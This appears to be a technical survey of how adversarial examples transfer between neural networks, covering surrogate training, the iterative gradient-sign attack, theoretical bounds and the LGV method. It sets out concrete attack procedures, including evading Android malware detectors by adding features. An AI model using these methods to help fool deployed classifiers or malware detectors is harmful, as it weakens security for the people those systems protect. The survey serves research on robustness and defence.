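# Transferability of adversarial examples across neural network architectures and tasks beyond image classification

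## Surrogate models and the question of generality

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they altered photographs by amounts too small to see and got AlexNet, an image classifier, to label all of them ostriches. An adversarial example made against one network often fools another, even one with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transferability. It lets an attacker fool a model without seeing its internal workings, and it suggests that separately trained networks share some of their mistakes.

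Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* that nearly all of the evidence on transferability comes from image classifiers. How far this evidence applies to other networks and other data is much less clear.

Formally, a classifier $f$ with weights $\theta$ assigns a label to an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. An adversarial example is $x + \delta$ such that

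$$f(x+\delta;\theta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

Most work on images uses the maximum norm, $p = \infty$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Ideally the attacker could make any change that leaves a human giving the same label, but nobody knows how to specify that set, so researchers use a small ball around the original image instead. The usual radius in transfer studies is 16/255 of the intensity range. In his doctoral dissertation, *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples*, Gubri (2023) objects that this radius isn't small, and he reproduces an image of a frog that at 16/255 has started to look like a deer.

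### The attacker who sends no queries

An attacker who has the weights of the target, the model they want to fool, can compute adversarial examples on it directly. Otherwise, they can train or download another model, called the surrogate, compute the examples on that, and hope they also fool the target.

Studies differ widely in how much the attacker may learn from the target. In the strictest common setting, which Gubri calls "NoBox", the attacker can't submit inputs to the target and see its answers. This restriction is sometimes realistic. A service may limit queries, or the target may sit behind a camera, so that each test requires printing an image, putting it up on site and photographing it, and attacks that rely on queries typically need hundreds or thousands of answers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a public contest, describes how attackers who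 can't query the target can still train their own model on the target's dataset or on another drawn from the same distribution. It reports that the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

The ban on queries also covers tuning, so an attacker can't use the target to find the point in training at which their surrogate works best. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) instead made a thousand adversarial examples from validation images and tested them on a separate set of models that stood in for the real targets. An attacker in a new domain would need similar stand-ins or would have to guess.

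Training the surrogate also takes 67 to 670 times as much computation as the attack. Gubri counts about 167 million forward and backward passes to train one standard network for 130 epochs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and between 250,000 and 2.5 million to attack all 50,000 of its test images. Yet by his account, almost all researchers before around 2020 used surrogates from standard training and worked on improving the attack instead.

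Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial example", also reported that such examples transfer. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves, trained a small network on each half and tested the adversarial examples for one network on the other. At the smallest distortion that fooled the first network, 5.9% of them fooled the second. When they enlarged the same distortions by a bit more than half, 43% did, against 2.7% for random noise of that larger size. They trained these networks with L-BFGS, an older optimiser, so transfer does not depend on stochastic gradient descent. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the work beyond neural networks. A decision tree misclassified 87% of the examples they had made against a logistic regression, though examples made against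 other kinds of model fooled deep networks much less often. They also fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon 96% of the time, but this figure isn't comparable with no-query results because they had trained their surrogate on the target's answers to 800 queries.

### The iterative gradient-sign attack

Nearly every image experiment on transfer uses the same short loop, or a variant of it. It grew out of the one-step method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Treat the model's loss as a linear function of the pixels near $x$. If each pixel may move by at most $\varepsilon$, a linear function rises fastest when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient's sign. The loss isn't really linear, so Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), took many small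 steps instead of one big one:

1. Start from the clean image, $x_0 = x$.
2. Run $x_i$ through the surrogate $f_s$, compute the loss $L$ against the true label, and backpropagate past the first layer to the pixels themselves. The result is the input gradient $g_i = \nabla_x L(f_s(x_i;\theta_s), y)$.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient: $x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$.
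4. Project back into the ball: if a pixel now differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$, set the difference to $\varepsilon$. Clip anything outside the valid intensity range.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Each round computes $x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\}$. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio chose the number of rounds with a rule of thumb: the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ in intensity levels out of 255. That gives 5 rounds for a radius of 4 and 20 for a radius of 16, enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the ball without wasting computation. The loop is called I-FGSM or BIM. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same loop with a random starting point inside the ball. It is the standard tool for testing a model's robustness, but Gubri found that its examples transfer less well than those of the plain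 loop. A popular variant adds momentum, so that each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps.

This procedure does not use the target, and it uses the surrogate's weights only to compute the gradient in step 2. With the attack held fixed, better surrogate training can therefore help only by supplying a better $g_i$, one that points in a direction that increases the target's loss as well as the surrogate's.

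### Counting successes

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the target. For $N$ examples and a target $f_t$ with weights $\theta_t$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_t(x_{\mathrm{adv},i};\theta_t) \neq y_i\big].$$

Transfer rates depend on which examples are counted and on the perturbation radius. Gubri and colleagues started only from images that every target in the study classified correctly, so that a target's ordinary errors didn't count as successes. Papernot and colleagues tuned their attacks until nearly every example fooled the model it was made on. The radius matters even more, and a transfer rate means very little without it. Using a standard ResNet-50 (a common convolutional network) as the surrogate and adding momentum to the attack, Gubri and colleagues measured average transfer rates over ten ImageNet targets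 of 12.3% at a radius of 2/255, 26.8% at 4/255 and 46.3% at 8/255.

All of these figures are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and so minimizes the loss for that label instead of maximizing the loss for the true one. Targeted attacks transfer far less easily. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), by Liu and colleagues, found that on ImageNet, existing methods produced untargeted examples that transferred readily and targeted ones that seldom did. Attacking several surrogates at once considerably raised the share of targeted examples that transferred. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that the distinction disappears for a model with only two possible outputs, since a detector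 that misclassifies a malicious file can only label it harmless.

### Two families of network, two kinds of optimiser

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across an image, so each early computation depends on a patch of neighbouring pixels, and each filter detects the same pattern everywhere. A transformer takes a sequence of elements and uses self-attention to weigh each element against all the others, whether or not they are neighbours. Transformers were first widely used for text; a vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into fixed-size patches and treats them as the sequence. This difference in architecture affects how well adversarial examples transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports a benchmark in which a basic attack computed on four CNNs together fooled each of them more than 99% of the time, but fooled a ViT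 only 32.2% of the time and three other transformer designs 53% to 68% of the time.

The families also tend to use different optimizers. CNN image classifiers usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes small steps down the loss gradient, computed on random batches of data. Transformers, especially language models, usually use Adam or a related optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. Gubri counts Adam as a variant of SGD, and in that broad sense "needs only SGD" covers almost every network in use. But a recipe that specifies a particular high learning rate for plain SGD has no obvious counterpart for Adam, because the same value produces steps of a quite different size.

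### Three ways to change how a surrogate learns

Proposed methods for building better surrogates differ widely in how much they change ordinary training. This affects how generally they can be used, because anything extra a method requires must also be available in each new domain.

The surrogate techniques that change training the least keep the same loss, data and optimiser. The attacker stops training early, changes the learning rate, or keeps weights other than the final ones. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) uses the mean of weights saved during training. Large Geometric Vicinity (LGV) runs SGD for a few more epochs at a high constant learning rate and attacks the many sets of weights it saves. These are the SGD-only techniques. For transformers, the term is used more loosely to mean that the attacker keeps the usual optimiser, whichever it is, and changes only how it runs or what to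 save.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) changes the optimiser. At each step it looks for the highest loss near the current weights and lowers that loss, which requires one extra gradient computation. Methods that change the surrogate's training images or target outputs need even more computation. Slight adversarial training uses images with tiny adversarial perturbations, and distillation trains the surrogate to imitate another model's outputs.

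| What changes | Techniques | Training cost on ImageNet, ordinary SGD = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| How SGD runs, or which weights to keep | Early stopping, learning rate, SWA, LGV | 0.77 for early stopping, 1.00 for SWA; LGV adds about ten epochs |
| The optimiser | SAM | 2 |
| The objective or the data | Slight adversarial training, distillation | 4 for slight adversarial training |

The multiples come from Gubri and colleagues, who counted forward and backward passes, and the ten epochs for LGV come from Gubri's dissertation. I put less weight on compute than on another problem with the bottom row. Unlike early stopping, adversarial training needs a workable definition of a small change to the input before training can begin, because it runs an attack inside the training loop.

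### What the dissertation leaves open

*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, ranks three kinds of transfer from easiest to hardest: between copies of one architecture trained on different data, between architectures trained for the same task, and between networks trained for different tasks. Gubri's experiments go as far as the second kind. He trained surrogates on ImageNet, MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested them against other image classifiers. His surrogates, which were CNNs, beat the baselines against ViT targets, but their success rates were still "quite low". In his closing chapter, he asks for ViT surrogates to be tested because the space of their weights "may behave differently", and he calls transfer against language classifiers "mostly unexplored".

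Later attacks using ViT surrogates have had some success. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports an average success rate of 84.3% against six CNNs, 33.4 points above a momentum baseline. However, its method modifies the surrogate's forward pass during the attack, so the result does not answer the question about training.

A much bolder claim in the same closing chapter is that improving transfer through the surrogate's weights has the advantage of "domain invariance". One of the most popular alternatives is to resize and pad the image at random before computing each gradient, which keeps the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely. This can't sensibly be done to a sentence. Other techniques reroute gradients through skip connections, the shortcuts between layers in ResNets, so they can't be applied to a network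 without such connections. But every neural network has weights, and almost every one learns them by minimizing a loss. A technique that needs nothing more should therefore run on any architecture and any kind of data.

This seems right about where the techniques can run, but Gubri's evidence on whether they help comes only from images.

The argument also has a gap. Surrogate training improves the gradient in step 2 of the attack, but steps 3 and 4 must still turn that gradient into a permissible input. This is almost trivial for images, because slightly raising or lowering a pixel's value still produces an image. Words can't be adjusted this way. The gradient may point to a spot between "good" and "decent" where the language has no word, so the attacker must pick a real substitute and check that the sentence keeps its meaning. Similarly, a malicious program must still run after it is changed.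 The radius $\varepsilon$ has no ready equivalent in such cases, so "slightly changed" also needs a new definition. The surrogate's weights alone don't determine how much of a better surrogate's advantage remains after the conversion.

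## Why an attack on one model works on another

How much a transferred attack harms the target model depends on how similar the gradients of the source and target models are. For very small perturbations, calculus gives the exact relation. Most theoretical work on transferability is an attempt to extend that relation to the larger perturbations used in real attacks.

### The first-order result

Write $L_s$ and $L_t$ for the losses of the surrogate and the target on the true label, and $g_s$ and $g_t$ for their gradients with respect to the input $x$. For a small change $\delta$, the target's loss is roughly linear:

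$$L_t(x+\delta) \approx L_t(x) + \delta^\top g_t .$$

The attacker doesn't know $g_t$. If the limit is on the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, their best move on the surrogate is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along its gradient, $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_s/\|g_s\|$. Substituting this gives the rise in the target's loss:

$$\Delta L_t \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{g_s^\top g_t}{\|g_s\|} = \varepsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos(g_s,g_t).$$

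The cosine is the gradient alignment. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The result does not depend on the length of $g_s$, so a surrogate with a steep loss has no advantage over one with a shallow loss.

If an input has two coordinates, the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then the step is (0.06, 0.08), because the gradient has length 5. A target with gradient (4, 3) has an alignment of 24/25 = 0.96, and its loss rises by 0.06 × 4 + 0.08 × 3 = 0.48. An attacker who knew the target's gradient could have raised the loss by 0.50. For a target with gradient (4, −3), the two terms cancel and the loss doesn't change.

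The gradient-sign attack limits the change to each pixel instead, so its step here is (0.1, 0.1). That raises the first target's loss by 0.7, as much as a direct attack could, and the second target's by 0.1. The cosine no longer gives the exact answer, but agreement between the two gradients still matters, because changing a pixel raises the target's loss if they have the same sign there and lowers it if they don't.

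Alignment can be useful well below 0.96. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and a random direction in a space that large typically has a cosine of about 0.002 with any given gradient. An alignment of 0.1 is about fifty times larger. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random noise did far less damage than a transferred perturbation of the same size.

### What curvature does to the guarantee

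The gradient usually changes as the input moves. Suppose it changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, in which case the loss is called $\beta$-smooth. A small $\beta$ means a smooth loss, and $\beta = 0$ a linear one. The rise in the target's loss then lies between two limits:

$$\varepsilon\|g_t\|\cos(g_s,g_t) - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon^2 \;\le\; \Delta L_t \;\le\; \varepsilon\|g_t\|\cos(g_s,g_t) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon^2 .$$

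With $\beta = 10$, the first target above is guaranteed to lose at least 0.43. If the attacker takes a step ten times as long, the linear gain grows tenfold to 4.8, but the curvature term grows a hundredfold to 5, so the target is no longer guaranteed to lose anything.

The loss of the target with the perpendicular gradient could rise by as much as 5 at that longer step, so perpendicular gradients at the original image don't rule out transfer.

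Standard attacks on images are long by this measure. Moving all 268,203 values by 16/255 displaces the image by a Euclidean distance of about 32. The attack recomputes the surrogate's gradient after every round, so alignment matters at each point along the path, not only at the start. But with ten equal rounds, each still covers a distance of about 3.

### Three factors, tested on digits and malware

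Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the first-order result and tested it with three measurable quantities:

- The size of the target's input gradients, $\|g_t\|$, which sets a ceiling on what any attack can achieve in a small step.
- The alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the target's.
- The variability of the surrogate's loss. This is the variance of the loss at a given point when one retrains the surrogate on fresh samples of the same kind of data.

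Variability doesn't appear in the first-order formula, but it may affect where a many-step attack ends up. If the surrogate's loss surface changes a lot from one training set to another, the peak that the attack climbs may exist only for the set the surrogate was trained on. An attacker can change alignment and variability by training the surrogate differently, but can't change the target's gradients.

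The first experiment used images of the digits 8 and 9 from MNIST. Demontis and colleagues trained high-complexity and low-complexity versions of linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, random forests and small neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. For most classifiers, low complexity meant stronger regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The surrogate and target models each trained on a separate set of 5,900 images, and the attacker sent no queries to the target.

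Low-complexity surrogates transferred better on average, and their losses varied less between training samples. The difference was statistically significant for every kind of surrogate with a usable gradient. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. Alignment, measured on the unmodified images, correlated with the transferred attack's damage as a fraction of a direct attack's.

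Gradient size was a less general guide to vulnerability. Within a given learning algorithm, the low-complexity version had smaller input gradients and was harder to fool. This pattern did not hold across algorithms, where the high-complexity logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable model. Comparing the raw gradient sizes of a CNN and a transformer would therefore be a poor way to tell which is easier to attack.

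Random forests have no input gradient, yet attacks made on most of the other models fooled them with small changes. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

The second experiment used Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android applications. Each application is represented as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a given permission or contains a suspicious web address. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative features and attacked 1,000 malicious applications by adding up to 30 features to each. They removed none, since that might break the malware. An attack succeeded if the detector classified the application as legitimate with its threshold set to flag only 0.5% of legitimate applications.

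They report that the main findings held here too, with p-values of 0.02 or less for the comparison of high- and low-complexity surrogates. With ten repetitions, that corresponds to splits of ten to none or nine to one, which shows that the effect is consistent but not that it is large. Random forests resisted the attacks much better than they did on digits, because changing a few features rarely affects every tree.

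This is early evidence that the choice of surrogate matters outside images, but the test was easy. The linear support vector machine, logistic regression and the ridge classifier all compute a weighted sum of the features, and the attack maximized that sum directly. The first-order formula is exact for these models at any step size, including a change from 0 to 1. The neural networks had only two hidden layers of 200 units, so the result is weak evidence about deep networks.

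The same study found that in poisoning attacks, where the attacker corrupts the training data, the best surrogates were generally about as complex as the target, so a simpler surrogate is not always better.

### Bounds for smooth models

In *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of networks that don't share weaknesses, Yang and colleagues formally bound the probability of transfer, taking curvature into account. They count an attack as transferring only if both models classify the clean input correctly and misclassify the adversarial one. They assume that both losses are $\beta$-smooth over the whole input space and that the attack stays within a Euclidean radius $\varepsilon$. Let $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest cosines between the two models' gradients at any input, with any label.

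The lower bound is simplest for an untargeted attack that always fools the surrogate, with two models that make no errors on clean data. It then reduces to

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; \frac{c_s - c_t - \varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}}{\varepsilon - c_t}.$$

Here every successful attack must move at least $c_s$ along the surrogate's gradient, and moving $c_t$ along the target's gradient is always enough to fool the target. Curvature lowers $c_s$ and raises $c_t$, so the guarantee weakens as the models become less smooth. Higher alignment strengthens the guarantee.

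This condition is very hard to meet, though. No attack can move an input by more than $\varepsilon$, so $c_s$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and $c_t$ is positive for any target that is reasonably confident on clean images. The bound can therefore rise above zero only if $S_{\min}$ exceeds 0.5. Since $S_{\min}$ is a worst case over every input and every label, a single input with perpendicular gradients is enough to void the guarantee. For deep networks, the theorem is useful for predicting the direction of each effect but not for calculating a probability.

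The upper bound needs one more assumption, that no input gradient is longer than $B$:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_s + \xi_t}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

The numerator adds the two models' average losses on clean data, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to a wrong label on a clean input. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive, which restricts it to small radii.

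As an invented example, suppose the average losses sum to 0.2, with $\ell_{\min} = 4$, $\varepsilon B = 1$ and $\beta\varepsilon^2 = 0.2$. If the gradients can be parallel, at most 11.1% of attacks transfer. Making the gradients perpendicular everywhere lowers this bound only to 9.6%, whereas halving their length while leaving them parallel lowers it to 7.1%.

Geometry also explains why perpendicular gradients offer so little protection. Two decision boundaries can zigzag along the same straight line, one rising at 45 degrees wherever the other falls at 45 degrees. Their gradients are then perpendicular at almost every point, but the boundaries are never far apart, so an input pushed well past one has also crossed the other. Boundaries can stay this close while their gradients are perpendicular only if they have sharp corners, which a small $\beta$ rules out.

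Yang and colleagues tested the idea by training ensembles with and without a penalty for lack of smoothness. With a penalty on gradient similarity alone, the MNIST ensemble had 0% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack at radius 0.1. With both penalties, it had 93.0%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy at the smaller of two radii rose from 0% to 50.5%. But these attacks had full access to the ensemble, and smoother networks are harder to attack directly, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to reduced transfer between the members.

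An attacker wants adversarial examples to transfer, which this defence tries to prevent. A smoother surrogate strengthens the guarantee, but the training that makes it smooth may also make its gradients less similar to the target's. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* examines this trade-off for surrogates with slight adversarial training.

### Flat in the input or flat in the weights

Smoothness in the sense of $\beta$ is a property of the whole input space. Flatness concerns the neighbourhood of one point, and researchers use the word for two different things:

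$$\max_{\|e\|\le\rho}\big|L(x_{\mathrm{adv}}+e;\theta)-L(x_{\mathrm{adv}};\theta)\big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\|u\|\le\rho}\big[L(x;\theta+u)-L(x;\theta)\big].$$

The left expression is small when the loss is flat in the input, meaning that it changes little as the adversarial example moves and the network stays fixed. The right expression is small when the loss is flat in the weights, so that it changes little as the network changes and the image stays fixed. SAM trains for flatness in the weights, while an attacker can look for flatness in the input without changing the surrogate's training.

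Flatness of the loss in the weights is loosely related to flatness in the input. If a network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $W$, then moving $x$ by $e$ has the same effect as adding $We\,x^\top/\|x\|^2$ to $W$. A loss that barely responds to small changes in $W$ at some image therefore barely responds to small changes in that image. But training produces flatness in the weights at training images, and adversarial examples are unusual inputs by design, so the same flatness may not hold for them. One attempt to address this gap is Gubri's surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis, which treats the two models' loss surfaces as shifted relative to each other.

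### A theorem about flatness and many surrogates

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, proved a bound linking transfer to flatness in the input. They treat the surrogates as a random sample from one population of models and the targets as members of another. They reverse the sign of the loss, so a low value means a successful attack and the attacker looks for a flat minimum instead of a flat peak.

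Let $R_t$ be the expected failure of an adversarial example over the population of targets, and $\hat R_s$ its average failure on the $K$ surrogates that the attacker actually has. With high probability over the draw of surrogates,

$$R_t(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) \le \hat R_s(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) + \Big[\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_s(x_{\mathrm{adv}}+e)-\hat R_s(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\Big] + \frac{D}{c_1} + c_2 r + \epsilon_K .$$

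The term in brackets is the sharpness around the adversarial example. $D$ measures the shift between the surrogate and target populations, counting only inputs whose expected failure on the surrogates is at most $r$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ must jointly satisfy a constraint. The last term, $\epsilon_K$, accounts for the error from using a finite sample of surrogates, and it shrinks as $K$ grows.

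The proof first splits the failure on targets into the failure on surrogates plus the gap between the two populations, and bounds the gap by $D$. It then takes a standard argument from learning theory about how a model trained on sample data does on new data, and applies it to how an adversarial example fitted to sample models does on new models. The standard argument assumes that the sample and new models come from the same population. A CNN surrogate and a transformer target don't, so the proof uses $D$ to account for the difference.

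The bound is a weak guarantee. The attacker can't compute $D$, because it depends on models they have never seen. In its simplest version, $D$ is the largest gap in average failure between the two populations, so that part of the theorem is nearly true by definition. The finite-sample term is also large. For a 299-by-299 colour image, a loss scaled from 0 to 1 and $\rho$ equal to the attack radius, $\epsilon_K$ stays above 1, the maximum loss, until the attacker has more than 46,000 surrogates. A wider neighbourhood reduces that number, but the sharpness term must then cover a larger region.

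The theorem is more useful for classifying attacks. According to Zheng and colleagues, momentum lowers the failure on the surrogates, some newer attacks also lower the sharpness, and random resizing and LGV both address the shift by producing many variants of one model. LGV's benefit therefore falls under model diversity rather than flatness, although its weights come from a region that researchers often call flat.

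Experiments are needed to determine whether such variants reduce the shift. Even a hundred sets of weights from one CNN's training run all belong to CNNs, and the proof does not show that they resemble a transformer. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend diversity on two levels. They combine ordinary and adversarially trained versions of both CNNs and transformer-like networks, and within each group they collect weights while SGD runs at a constant learning rate. For each surrogate in turn, their attack finds the small extra change that most weakens the adversarial example on that surrogate, then adjusts the example to withstand it. They report that the attack outperformed 23 earlier ones on two image datasets, and that diversity and flatness each contributed.

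### When flatness misleads

A region can look flat because the attacker examined too little of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, call this deceptive flatness and trace it to two ways of measuring flatness in the input. With $A$ for the attack's failure on the surrogate and a ball of radius $\xi$ around the adversarial example, these are

$$\Psi_0 = \max_{x'}\big[A(x')-A(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big], \qquad \Psi_1 = \xi\,\max_{x'}\|\nabla A(x')\|_2 .$$

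$\Psi_0$ is the largest loss of attack strength anywhere in the ball, and $\Psi_1$ depends on the steepest slope in it.

Suppose that failure is constant within 0.1 of the adversarial example and then rises with a slope of 50. At $\xi = 0.05$, $\Psi_0$ and $\Psi_1$ are both zero, so the example looks ideal. At $\xi = 0.2$, they are 5 and 10. If the target has the same surface shifted by 0.15, the example lands on the slope and failure rises by 2.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such small plateaus may come from unstable training of the surrogate or from parts of the loss function that saturate.

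To fix this, they penalize a weighted average of the two measures. They prove that the expected failure on the target, near the adversarial example, is at most the failure on the surrogate plus this average plus a term for the difference between the models. However, the proof gives no reason to prefer the average to $\Psi_0$ alone. It relies on $\Psi_0$ never exceeding $\Psi_1$, so $\Psi_0$ alone would give a tighter bound. As exactly defined, $\Psi_1$ always reflects a steep slope inside the ball. The attack can still miss a steep slope just outside the ball, or one inside it if it checks only a few points there.

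The attack they tested also departs from the theory. A first version that followed the formula did much worse, so they added the plain gradients at three neighbouring points. At their published settings, the flatness terms have a combined weight of about 0.003, against 1 for each of four plain gradients. Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood also favours broad peaks, so the attack's success is compatible with the idea that flatness in the input helps, but it is weak evidence for this particular measure of flatness.

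### What carries over to other data

This mathematics is not specific to images. The first-order formula needs an input made of numbers, a loss with a gradient, and steps short enough for the loss to be roughly linear. Recorded sound meets these conditions about as well as a photograph does. Object detectors take the same pixels as classifiers, so one can compare the gradients of the two using the same cosine.

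Text is a harder case because an attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes to a word. Replacing one word with another changes its numerical vector from $v$ to $v'$, and the first-order estimate of the effect is $(v'-v)^\top g_t$. This estimate can be off by as much as $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|v'-v\|^2$, and the attacker can't shrink the error by taking a smaller step, since $v'$ must be the vector of an actual word. A surrogate with better-aligned gradients should still help rank candidate words, but its advantage should fade as the smallest permissible edit gets larger or the target's loss more curved.

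*TRS* also gives a bound that does not depend on gradients or small steps. Suppose two classifiers each err on at most a share $r$ of ordinary inputs, and the probability of any event differs by at most $\rho$ between ordinary and attacked inputs. Then the classifiers disagree on at most $2r+\rho$ of the attacked inputs. The bound applies to sentences and programs as well as images, but it is too loose to be useful for any effective attack. If an attack preserves the true labels and raises a classifier's error rate from 5% to 90%, $\rho$ must be at least 0.85. The bound then allows the two models to disagree on 95% of the attacked inputs.

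Alignment also requires both models to take the same input. Demontis and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which features the target uses. Two malware detectors with different feature lists, or two language models that split a sentence into different tokens, have gradients with different numbers of entries, so the cosine between them is undefined until someone traces both back to the original file or text. Attacks on a network's internal representations have a similar problem even when the inputs match, because two networks can compute the same function in unrelated internal coordinates.

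## Many surrogates from one training run

Attacking several surrogates at once makes an adversarial example less dependent on the quirks of any one of them. Training even one surrogate from scratch takes far more compute than the attack does. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) gets dozens of usable surrogates by briefly extending the training of a single network, which takes much less compute than training each one from scratch.

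### How LGV works

The procedure changes ordinary training very little:

1. Start from a ResNet-50 that has finished its normal training. Here that took 130 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 epochs.
2. Run SGD for another 10 epochs on the same data with the same loss, but hold the learning rate at 0.05.
3. Save the weights four times an epoch, which gives 40 models.
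4. Shuffle the models and run the iterative gradient-sign attack for 50 steps. Compute each step's gradient on the next model, and start over when the models run out.

The attack still computes one gradient per step, so it takes no more compute than attacking a single model. The extra training adds less than 8% to the original run, and five epochs did nearly as well as ten against most targets.

The high learning rate is essential. Normal training ends with small steps, which let the weights settle into a minimum of the loss. A learning rate of 0.05 makes the steps large enough to move them out of it, and the training loss jumped from 0.95 to 3.1 during the first extra epochs. The surrogate's accuracy also fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, even though its adversarial examples transferred much better. Learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1 all reliably improved transfer. At a learning rate of 1, training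 became chaotic and the transfer rate against another ResNet-50 fell to 9%.

### The founding results

Gubri and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on eight CNNs: a separately trained ResNet-50, three relatives of it, DenseNet-201, VGG19 and two versions of Inception. They used 2,000 ImageNet images that all eight targets classified correctly and a radius of 4/255, a quarter of the usual one. They did this three times, with different images and a different starting network each time.

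Compared with one ordinary surrogate, LGV raised the transfer rate from 45.3% to 95.4% against ResNet-50, from 16.6% to 67.8% against VGG19 and from 5.3% to 25.3% against Inception v3. The rate roughly doubled against ResNet-50, the target most like the surrogate, and more than quadrupled against the other two, but about three quarters of the examples still failed against Inception v3.

LGV alone also beat every tested combination of momentum, random resizing and two techniques that alter the network during the attack, though its lead over the best combination was less than two points against Inception v3. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* warns that comparing different categories of attack in this way can mislead, because an attacker can use several at once. Adding resizing and momentum to LGV raised its rate against Inception v3 to 45.4%. However, favouring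 the gradients from skip connections lowered LGV's rate against ResNet-50 to 86.9%.

One weakness is that Gubri and colleagues chose the learning rate by testing candidates on the same eight targets, although with different images. An attacker who isn't allowed to query the targets couldn't do this. It probably made little difference, since a wide range of learning rates worked.

### Noise, averages and borrowed deviations

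Gubri and colleagues built several simpler surrogates to find out why models from around one minimum would help against a network that reached a different minimum on its own.

They began by adding random Gaussian noise to the ordinary network's weights, with a fresh draw at every attack step. This raised the transfer rate against all eight targets. Adding noise directly to the input gradient didn't help at any strength they tried. For a small weight change $e$, a first-order expansion gives

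$$\nabla_x L(x;w_0+e) \approx \nabla_x L(x;w_0) + J e ,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the input gradient with respect to the weights. Plain noise on the gradient pushes it equally in all directions. Noise on the weights pushes it mainly in the directions where slightly different networks disagree. Over many steps these disagreements presumably cancel, while whatever the networks have in common adds up.

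They also attacked a single model whose weights $\bar w$ are the average of the 40 saved sets. The deviations $w_k - \bar w$ sum to zero, so their first-order effects cancel:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(x;w_k) \approx \nabla_x L(x;\bar w).$$

If the models lie close enough together, attacking the average should work about as well as attacking all of them. In practice, attacking the average gave about four fifths of LGV's gain against ResNet-50, half against VGG19 and a third against Inception v3.

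Two further surrogates kept the average but replaced the deviations around it, one with random noise and the other with deviations from a second LGV run that started from an independently trained ResNet-50.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.3% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary network, noise on the weights | 60.6% | 22.7% | 6.6% |
| LGV average alone | 84.9% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
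| LGV average with noise | 90.2% | 47.4% | 13.5% |
| LGV average with borrowed deviations | 94.3% | 57.4% | 18.7% |
| LGV, all 40 models | 95.4% | 67.8% | 25.3% |

Borrowed deviations clearly outperformed noise. They also helped an ordinary network when Gubri and colleagues halved them first. At full size, they pushed the network out of its low-loss region, and the transfer rate was on average 33 points lower than at half size.

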